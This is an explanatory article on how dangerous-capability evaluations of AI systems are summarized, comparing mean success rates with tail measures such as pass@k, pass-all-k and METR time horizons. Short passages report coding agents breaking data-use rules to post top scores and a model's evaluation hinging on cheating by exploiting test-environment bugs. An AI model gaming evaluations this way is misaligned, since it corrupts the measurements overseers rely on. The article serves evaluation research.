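# Average and tail-based summaries of AI performance on dangerous tasks

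## From repeated runs to a single score

AI developers, government institutes and independent testing firms run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can carry out, or help a person carry out, tasks linked to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. The same system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so careful evaluators run it several times on each of many tasks. They then have to summarize hundreds or thousands of successes and failures in a few numbers that a developer or regulator can act on.

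Most published results use the mean success rate, the average of how often the system succeeds. Other summaries describe the tail, the rare and extreme results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and conditional value at risk is the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of cases. An average and a tail summary can rank two systems in opposite orders, so which system looks more dangerous can depend on the summary used.

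### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. An agent is a model inside a program that gives it tools and feeds back the results. It makes thousands of these draws in a single session, and each draw changes the text that all later draws depend on.

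A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending an open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was changing server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together in a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums depend slightly on that order. When the researchers used routines whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

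Small differences between runs can decide whether an agent succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Two of their temperature-zero runs, on an issue in the Django web framework, shared the first 93 tokens of reasoning. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the problem. Across the twelve configurations they tested, the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of ten passes was used. Slight differences in tool response times can add further variation, as can companies that host models, which may change the build or routing behind a model's name at any time.

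### Attempts and success probabilities

An attempt, or run, is one independent try by the system at one task, from the start until it succeeds, fails or reaches a set limit. Attempts are independent because each begins in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier tries. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cybersecurity challenges, describes one challenge with a limit of 100 iterations and another with a limit of 1,000. A system that needed 101 iterations for the first challenge would count as having failed. The grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether an attempt succeeded.

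The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p as a fixed and generally unknown number for each combination of task, agent set-up and grader. Outcomes can vary between attempts, but p stays the same. An evaluator who sees c successes in n attempts estimates p as c/n, so 22 successes in 100 attempts give an estimate of 0.22. No successes in 100 attempts give an estimate of zero, although the true p could easily be 0.01. Because p depends on the agent as well as the task, another agent may have a very different p on the same task.

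The raw results therefore form a table with one column per task and one row per attempt, and each column's average is an estimate of that task's p. Real tables vary surprisingly widely. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. It succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the remaining six. Almost every column is all successes or all failures, so rerunning the system changes very little.

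*ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, reports results that varied between runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running inside the Claude Code agent program, attempted the 107 tasks three times under identical settings. It solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times. When a system succeeds only sometimes on most of the tasks it ever solves, the evaluator has to decide how much an occasional success should count.

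### A ten-task example

An invented example illustrates that decision. A test set has ten tasks. A success at any of the eight ordinary tasks does 1 unit of harm, and a success at either of the two severe tasks does 100. The evaluators take these harm figures as given. The table shows each system's p for each type of task, which is the same for every task of that type.

| | Each of 8 ordinary tasks | Each of 2 severe tasks |
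|---|---|---|
| Harm if an attempt succeeds | 1 | 100 |
| System A: p | 0.9 | 0 |
| System B: p | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Which system is more dangerous? System A is clearly more capable on eight of the ten tasks. But System B succeeds at the severe tasks in one of every 50 attempts, while System A can't do them no matter how many attempts it gets.

In practice, evaluators can't observe p directly, and no finite number of failures could establish that System A's p is exactly zero. The example assumes the true values are known so that any disagreement between two summaries comes from the summaries, not from sampling error.

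### Attempts, tasks and set-ups

A single score can combine results across repeated attempts at one task, across tasks, or across set-ups of the system. People often fail to distinguish these three kinds of combination, which measure different things.

Succeeding on variants of a task is different from succeeding on repeated runs of the same task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports on 33 types of office-software task, with ten variants of each that keep the operation the same but change the records and field values. One agent succeeded on 78.7% of tasks overall but handled all ten variants for only 40.6% of the task types. This gap reflects how robust the agent is to new details. Measuring how often it would succeed on exactly the same records would take repeated runs of one variant.

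Milletarì and Kundu work out what happens when an evaluator mixes up attempts and tasks. Suppose that M tasks come at random from some larger population, that the system makes N attempts at each, and that τ² is the variance of the true p between tasks. The variance of the overall average is then

τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(N·M),

where E[p(1 − p)] is the average run-to-run noise of a single attempt. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating all 400 outcomes as separate tasks gave a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.025. Keeping the task structure gave 0.073, almost three times as much. The larger figure applies when the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the tasks in hand. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the two targets different names in its publication AI 800-3: benchmark accuracy is performance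 on this fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar ones. For severe harms the wider population is often what people care about, and dangerous-capability test sets are seldom anything like a random sample of it.

A set-up includes the prompt, the tools, the surrounding program, the version of the model and the limits on each attempt, and changing any of these can change p. Aggarwal and colleagues gave the same GPT-6 Astra a faster connection to the desktop, which cut the time between an action and the next screenshot from seconds to milliseconds. It then succeeded in all five runs on 40 tasks, in four runs on four tasks, in one run on one task, and in none on five tasks. The average fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, while the number of tasks solved at least once rose from 44 to 45. That increase rests on a single success, so it is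 weak evidence of anything, but the average and the tail did move in opposite directions.

The grader is also part of the set-up, and sometimes it affects the results more than the rest does. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge the safety of 141 exchanges, using five versions of the judging prompt and three temperatures. Disagreement between the judges about particular exchanges accounted for about 44% of the variance in the results, while prompt wording and temperature accounted for less than 5% each. An evaluator who reran the same judge with the same prompt would have missed most of that variance.

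### Which tail is the worrying one

For a dangerous capability, success is the bad outcome, so the evaluator worries about the highest p on a severe task, or the single set-up that makes a break-in work. For a safeguard, such as training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the evaluator worries about the request on which the safeguard fails most often. An ordinary product that people depend on is like a safeguard in this respect. In comments to NIST on its draft guidance for benchmark evaluations, researchers at Princeton University quote NIST's own definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure". A product that succeeds 95% of the time on average can fall well short of that definition.

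In safeguard tests, the equivalent of p is the probability that a fixed query draws a harmful output from a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and find that many queries the model usually refuses still have a small chance of drawing a harmful output, often under 0.01. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A harmful output is a failure for the safeguard's developer but a success for the person trying to get round it, so whether these queries fall in the upper or lower tail depends on whose success the evaluator counts.

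Bjarnason and colleagues report that an agent built on the DeepSWE-preview model solved 34.4% of its software tasks on an average single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. They use the usual labels, calling 52.9% an optimistic bound and 15.5% a pessimistic one, which makes sense for someone who wants software fixed. If the tasks were attacks on hospitals, 52.9% would be the pessimistic bound and 15.5% the optimistic one.

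### Rare successes and flukes

The claim under test is that a system that succeeds rarely but repeatably may be more dangerous than one with a better average. Irregular's essay argues that if a system solves a challenge in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 per success, which many attackers can afford. The essay limits this argument to attackers who can keep trying. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes off the route, a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than the cost per success. The opposing concern is that tail scores exaggerate flukes, because the best of many noisy results tends to look impressive, and more so as the number of results grows.

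In Messing's simulation, a developer who tries ten configurations of equal true quality and reports the best one inflates the score by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over five prompts and three judges nearly halves the inflation. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Leaving them out cut the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but barely changed the gap between the pairings' averages.

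The programs behind those seven scores really did predict delays better on flights that the agents had never seen, because they had learned from extra data that the rules put off limits. So an extreme result can be a chance event or a real effect with a cause that the evaluator didn't intend to measure, and somebody has to read the run to find out which. Messing's inflation comes mostly from the judges. Some judges give higher scores than others across the board, which accounts for 73% of the variation that a developer could exploit. Rerunning the winning configuration with the same generous judge would largely repeat the inflated score, so exposing the inflation takes other judges. A rare success is therefore worrying when it recurs in fresh attempts and a different grader still counts it as a success. System B meets that standard by construction. Its 0.02 is the true probability of a real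 success, so it would keep producing about one success in every fifty attempts at a severe task.

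## The mean success rate

To compute the mean success rate, an evaluator estimates p for every task and averages the estimates, giving each task the same weight. For M tasks with per-attempt success probabilities p₁ to p_M it is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)/M.

In the ten-task example, System A's mean is (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.72 and System B's is (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.02)/10 = 0.484, so A looks much more capable. Many papers call this number pass@1, meaning pass@k with k = 1. Milletarì and Kundu show that in this case the standard estimator of pass@k equals the share of attempts that succeeded.

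The harm-weighted mean multiplies each p by the harm a success would do, and then averages the results. It gives the expected harm per attempt when the system tries every task once. For A it is (8 × 0.9 × 1 + 2 × 0 × 100)/10 = 0.72, and for B it is (8 × 0.6 × 1 + 2 × 0.02 × 100)/10 = 0.88. The weighting reverses the order of A and B, and 0.40 of B's 0.88 comes from two tasks at which B fails 98% of the time.

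This reversal is fairly fragile. B's lead disappears if a severe success does 60 units of harm instead of 100, or if B's true chance at a severe task is 0.012 instead of 0.02. The harm-weighted mean also seldom resembles the actual outcome. If each system tries each task once, B fails both severe tasks 96% of the time and does about 4.8 units of harm in total, less than the 7.2 expected from A. In the other 4% of cases, B does at least 100 units.

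### When the mean is the right summary

Suppose an actor spreads N attempts evenly over the M tasks. A task with success probability p gets N/M attempts and yields p × N/M successes on average. Adding these up over the tasks gives N times the mean success rate, however much p differs between tasks. In 1,000 attempts, System A should succeed about 720 times and System B about 484 times. If the attempts are independent, System B's total will typically differ from 484 by only about 14.

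When harms are many, small and additive, the mean success rate is enough to forecast the total harm, as long as successes that do more damage are given more weight. Automated fraud is a reasonable example, because each success takes money from someone and a hundred successes do roughly a hundred times the damage of one. Additivity needs checking because it doesn't always hold. An intruder who needs only one way into a particular network gains little from a second success at the same task, so the expected number of successes is the wrong measure in that case.

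The mean also suits an actor who gets one try, for example because a failed attempt would alert the defenders. If the actor is equally likely to face any task in the set, the chance of success is exactly the mean. But an actor who can choose the task does best with an ordinary task when using System A, for an expected harm of 0.9 per attempt, and with a severe task when using System B, for an expected harm of 2. In general, the expected harm per attempt is the sum of wᵢpᵢhᵢ over the tasks, where wᵢ is the share of attempts that go to task i and hᵢ is the harm of a success there. The plain mean sets every w to 1/M and every h to 1.

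The mean is also easy to measure. If evaluators run each system ten times on each of the ten tasks, the standard error is about 0.03 for A's mean and 0.04 for B's, and the difference of 0.236 between them is more than four times its own standard error. B's harm-weighted mean, estimated from the same runs, has a standard error of 0.63. B has a two-in-three chance of failing all 20 of its attempts at the severe tasks, in which case the estimate is near 0.48 and A appears more dangerous. One success on a severe task raises the estimate to about 1.48. Hardly any plausible set of results puts it near the true value of 0.88.

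Evaluators who use different numbers of runs can still compare their mean success rates, because a mean from five runs estimates the same quantity as a mean from fifty. The number of tasks solved at least once, by contrast, tends to grow with more runs. The number of runs does affect how precise the mean is. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and too rarely state how many runs they used.

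Comparing mean success rates also requires using the same tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a customer-service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the other 26, the same agents all had significantly higher success rates.

### What the mean hides

Two task sets can have the same mean of 0.1 but respond differently to retries. In the even set, every task has a p of 0.1. In the split set, half the tasks have a p of 0.2 and half have a p of zero. One pass through 100 tasks from either set gives ten successes on average, but retrying would eventually solve every task in the even set and never more than half of the split set. Rabanser and colleagues make a related complaint that accuracy scores can't distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from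 one that fails at random at the same overall rate. Such scores also can't distinguish a formatting mistake from a deleted file.

The mean success rate also depends on the pass mark, the score an attempt needs to count as a success. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, grades attempts on a continuous scale and reports both an average score and pass rates based on a pass mark of 0.75. An agent that scored 0.7 on every attempt would have an average score of 0.7 and a success rate of zero. Changing the pass mark also changes how agents rank against each other. When the benchmark's developers ranked agents by success in all three of their attempts, the ranking at 0.75 had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking at 0.80 and 0.74 with the ranking at 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. For a dangerous task, the pass mark should be based on what the actor needs, since a half-finished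 attack may be worthless or may leave the actor with little left to do.

Even with a sensible pass mark, equal increases in the mean success rate may not reflect equal increases in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. So a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on a set of dangerous tasks could be a larger or smaller advance than a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

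### Success on every attempt

Pass-all-k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it equals pᵏ. When p is 0.9, the probability that ten attempts all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a whole test set, the evaluator averages pᵏ over the tasks. When a task has c successes in n runs, the usual unbiased estimate of pᵏ is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, eight successes in ten runs give 28 all-success pairs out of 45, so the estimate of pass-all-2 is 0.62.

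*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure under the name pass^k. In this benchmark, which Rabanser and colleagues later cleaned, an agent handles retail orders or airline bookings for a customer played by a second language model. A program then compares the final state of the database with the only correct one. Yao and colleagues reasoned that pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick the working answer out of many, but that a customer-service agent has to get it right every time. They still kept the mean as their main measure. An agent built on GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass-all-8 was about 25%.

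If p had been 0.61 on every task, pass-all-8 would have been about 2%. The actual 25% means that the agent solved a good share of the tasks almost every time, though Yao and colleagues took the drop as a sign of fragility. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that when attempts share a hidden condition that affects their chances, pass-all-k is at least the mean raised to the power k. Here the hidden condition is the task. For k = 2, pass-all-k exceeds the squared mean by exactly the variance of p between tasks. Pass-all-2 is 0.01 in the even set and 0.02 in the split set, so two runs per task, on enough tasks, would distinguish the two sets, although their means are equal.

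The mean success rate and tail-based measures can rank models very differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on agents that made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the mean, with 58.3%, but second on pass-all-20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, with 46.9% to Claude Opus 5's 47.5%. Most of Astra's successes must therefore come from tasks that it solves nearly every time. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass-all-20 was 17.6%. It would be more useful than Astra to someone who can try each task 20 times and needs only one success, but less useful to someone who needs the same task done correctly every day.

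Failures can be just as repeatable. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass-all-3 of zero on one group of tasks, and the best agent reached 0.111. The paper reports that the same failures recurred from attempt to attempt, although an agent can also score zero by solving some tasks once or twice but never all three times. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass-all-3 equalled its pass@3, which can only happen if it solved each task either three times or not at all.

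Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent solves it half the time and 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails. Consistency remained low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covered how agents handled rephrased instructions and whether they could tell when they were likely to fail, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases.

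Consistency scores need careful reading on dangerous tasks, because a system that nearly always fails scores close to the maximum. System B's p of 0.02 on the severe tasks would earn a consistency of 0.92. The rare successes that make B worrying barely affect the score. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar problem with agents that do legitimate work. They left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

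Pass-all-k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, says little about harm when an attacker can discard failures and keep one success. It matters more when a single failure ends the operation, as in a covert intrusion where the system must repeat a delicate step without setting off an alarm. With ten such steps, each with an independent 0.9 chance of success, the operation succeeds about 35% of the time, well below what a mean of 0.9 might suggest.

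### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, turns the mean success rate around. Instead of fixing a set of tasks and reporting how often a system succeeds, it fixes a success rate and reports how long the tasks are at which the system achieves it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task; in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the number was around eight. Finally it fits a logistic curve,

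ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b ln t,

where t is the human time and p is the predicted chance of success. The 50% horizon is the t at which the curve passes through 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which it passes through 0.8. Each point on the curve is in effect a mean success rate for tasks of one length. The 80% horizon is always the shorter of the two, because the system has to do better on average.

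The table gives three pairs of values from METR's original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running post on the forum LessWrong, relays the values for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4 hours 50 minutes. The last column is calculated rather than measured.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 20% horizon if the curve held |
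|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 min | 1 h 32 min | about 7 h |
| GPT-5 | 25 min | 2 h 17 min | about 12.5 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | about 52 h |

Because the logistic curve is symmetric, the ratio of the 20% horizon to the 50% horizon equals the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon is 27 minutes, a ratio of about 10.7, so the implied 20% horizon is about 52 hours. The 80% horizon barely changed from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, growing by two minutes, while the 50% horizon roughly doubled and the implied 20% horizon roughly quadrupled.

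There are good reasons to distrust the 52-hour figure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable even with its newer, larger suite. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was also very uncertain, with an upper confidence limit 4.4 times the estimate, which fell to 2.3 times when METR (2026) moved to the larger suite in January. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is in this flat range, where a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. Because difficulty rises faster beyond 30 minutes, the true 20% horizon is probably shorter than 52 hours.

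An evaluator who cares about low success rates can measure them directly on harder tasks. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends sorting tasks into difficulty levels, plotting the success rate at each level, and finding the level where the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. This requires tasks hard enough that the system fails most of them. METR has the opposite problem with a 99% horizon. It doesn't report one because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

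Newer models have pushed METR's measurements towards the limits of its task suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart. METR added that model in May 2026 with the warning about measurements above 16 hours, so there is no reliable 50% horizon to compare with the 4 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further METR update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take humans far longer.

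A horizon depends on the same choices as any mean, including how attempts are graded. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment instead of solving the task. The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and about 9 minutes inside Google. These aren't the same measurement as METR's, because the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. An average over tidy test tasks may therefore overstate how often a system would succeed at a real-world harmful project.

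A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that the system always solves half of all two-hour tasks and always fails the rest, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The same holds for a mean of 20%. If a system always solves one task in five and never solves the other four, it will still solve only 20% of the tasks after five tries at each. Even if p were 0.2 for every task, so that a success took five attempts on average, about a third of the tasks would remain unsolved after five tries.

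## Success within k attempts (pass@k)

An attempt with success probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.2 and k = 5, pass@k is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. For a whole test set, the evaluator computes pass@k for each task and then averages the results.

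While k is much smaller than 1/p, pass@k is close to kp, so each new attempt adds almost as much as the first. At k = 1/p, pass@k is about 63%, and later attempts add less and less. System B in the ten-task example, with p = 0.02 on each severe task, needs 35 attempts at one of them for an even chance of success and 149 for a 95% chance.

| Attempts per task (k) | System A, all ten tasks | System B, all ten tasks | System B, one severe task |
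|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.484 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

System B moves ahead at the fifth attempt. By then both systems have almost certainly solved each ordinary task, so a 10% chance at each severe task is enough to give B the lead. System A can never exceed 0.80 because its p on the severe tasks is zero.

The plain average still counts a severe task the same as an ordinary one. If each system makes 200 attempts at every task, and only the first success at a task does harm, the expected total harm is 8 units for System A and about 204 for System B, compared with 7.2 and 8.8 for one attempt per task. Counting only the first success fits the case of the network intruder discussed earlier, but for fraud the mean success rate remains the better measure.

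### From guided search to independent samples

The metric comes from research on systems that write programs, where tests can check each candidate automatically. In *SPoC* (2019), Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues studied systems that translate pseudocode into working programs. The top-ranked translation succeeded 25.6% of the time, and searching through alternatives, with a limit of 100 compilations per program, raised the success rate to 44.7%. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), which uses the same dataset, defines the measure as the fraction of problems that a method can solve in at most B attempts each, where an attempt means compiling one candidate program and running its tests.

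These early attempts weren't independent. Compilation errors made up 88.7% of the failures, and when a program failed to compile, Kulal and colleagues' system tried to identify the faulty line and concentrated on other translations of it. Learning from failures improved results in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020), which compares several methods on one of the dataset's test sets, all with a budget of 100. Plain best-first search solved 32.5% of the problems, Kulal and colleagues' method 34.2%, and a newer method that used the compiler's error messages to repair programs 38.5%.

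*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave pass@k its present form. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 Python problems with unit tests and drew many independent samples for each from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. This is probably because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, and pass@k needs only one of them to be right. An evaluator who tunes a system for its best mean success rate may therefore understate what it could do for someone with a hundred attempts.

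### Estimating pass@k from n runs

From s successes in n runs, Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for a task as

1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. C(n − s, k) counts the groups that contain only failures, so the estimate is the fraction of all groups of k runs that contain at least one success. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k.

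Suppose a system succeeds once in 16 runs and the evaluator wants pass@12. There are 1,820 possible groups of 12 runs, and 455 of them leave out the one success, so the estimated pass@12 is 1 − 455/1,820 = 0.75. Putting the estimate p = 1/16 into the pass@k formula gives a much lower figure, 1 − (15/16)¹² = 0.54.

The two answers differ because the second calculation amounts to drawing 12 times from the 16 observed runs, putting each run back before the next draw. Some draws repeat a run, so 12 draws cover only about 8.6 different runs on average. The unbiased estimator always uses 12 different runs, which are more likely to include the one success.

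Which answer is closer to the truth in a particular case depends partly on luck. If the true p is 1/16, the true pass@12 is 0.54, and an evaluator who sees exactly one success in 16 runs gets this value from the plain formula. But averaged over all possible outcomes of the 16 runs, the plain formula gives only 0.43. This is because pass@k rises more and more slowly as p increases, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

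The unbiased estimator is correct on average, but it changes in large steps. In this example it is 0 with no successes, 0.75 with one and 0.95 with two. If the true p is 1/16, those outcomes have probabilities of about 36%, 38% and 19%, so the estimate is never close to the true pass@k of 0.54. With one success, the estimate is always k/n, the chance that a random group of k runs includes the successful one, so sixteen more failures would halve the 0.75.

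These jumps largely average out over a hundred tasks but not over two severe ones, where one success in 32 runs moves the severe-task average from 0 to 0.375. Making n much larger than k reduces the jumps. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100. With 200 runs, a single success would give a pass@12 of 0.06.

If k equals n, the estimator gives 1 to any task with at least one success and 0 to the rest, so pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimator is undefined if k is larger than n. The evaluator then has to extrapolate from a model of how p varies between tasks.

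### When tasks differ

Putting the mean success rate into the formula causes the opposite error. In the even set described earlier, where every p is 0.1, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. In the split set, which has the same mean, the half with a p of 0.2 reach 0.89 and the rest stay at zero, so pass@10 is 0.45. Someone who knew only the mean would predict 0.65 for both sets.

When tasks differ in p, the probability of success on a single attempt, pass@k is always lower than it would be if every task had the mean p, for any k above 1. Extra attempts add little on easy tasks, which the model usually solves on the first attempt, and nothing on impossible ones. For k = 2, the shortfall is exactly the variance of p across tasks.

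Chen and colleagues give three sample problems on which Codex's p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. These values average 0.36, which would imply a pass@10 of 99% if all three problems were equally hard. The actual pass@10 is 63%, because Codex has only a 5% chance of solving the hardest problem in ten attempts. With 100 attempts, that chance is still 39%.

The same effect appears in SRE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark introduced in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026). It tests whether agents can work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. The benchmark has 262 compiled programs, built in different ways from 19 privately written originals. Each comes with six tasks, and an agent fully solves a program only if it completes all six. In the main test of repeated attempts, each model attempted each program four times, without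 cybersecurity safeguards or a spending limit.

GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort succeeded in 55.8% of attempts and solved 68.7% of the programs within four attempts. If every program had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 96%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports the 68.7%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same 68.7% but puts the share of successful attempts at 55.9%, a difference of about one attempt in 1,048.

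Most of the gap between 96% and 68.7% comes from differences in difficulty between kinds of program. Sol succeeded in about 94% of attempts on network protocols and on file formats, but in only 12.5% on games and 20% on malware, where the agent has to undo the effects of a simulated infection. If difficulty varied only between kinds, four attempts would solve about 76%. The remaining seven points come from differences within each kind. On games, for example, Sol succeeded in 25% of attempts when the program was written in C and 1.6% when it was written in Rust.

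The table compares other models from the same test. The last column is calculated from pass@1, and the pass@4 for Claude Mythos 5.1 is the sum of its results by program type and language.

| Model and reasoning effort | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@4 if all programs were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 52.3% | 67.2% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, maximum | 53.9% | 61.8% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 55.8% | 68.7% | 96% |
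| GPT-5.6 Cyber, maximum | 56.8% | 72.5% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 88.0% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

The first four rows are within five points of each other on a single attempt, but three more attempts add about 16 points for GPT-5.6 Cyber and only 8 for Claude Mythos 5.1. This difference can't be predicted from the pass@1 column. Mythos succeeded in at least 97% of attempts on protocols and file formats in every programming language and in no more than 16% on games and malware, so more attempts could add little.

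### Why averaged curves can follow a power law

On any one task, the chance of still having no success after k attempts falls exponentially. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, it shrinks by a tenth with every attempt. The average over many tasks can fall far more slowly. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports this for maths and coding problems, where the negative logarithm of pass@k was roughly proportional to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share follows a power law.

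*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains how exponential curves can average to a power law. In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test set. The unsolved share after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k + 1), so 10% of the tasks remain unsolved after nine attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had a p of 0.5, with the same mean success rate, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after nine.

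A more flexible description is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Near zero, the density of tasks is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹, so a small value of a means that many tasks have a tiny p. The expected unsolved share is

E[(1 − p)ᵏ] = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + k)/(Γ(b)Γ(a + b + k)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k this is proportional to k⁻ᵃ. The second parameter, b, changes the height of the curve but not how fast it falls.

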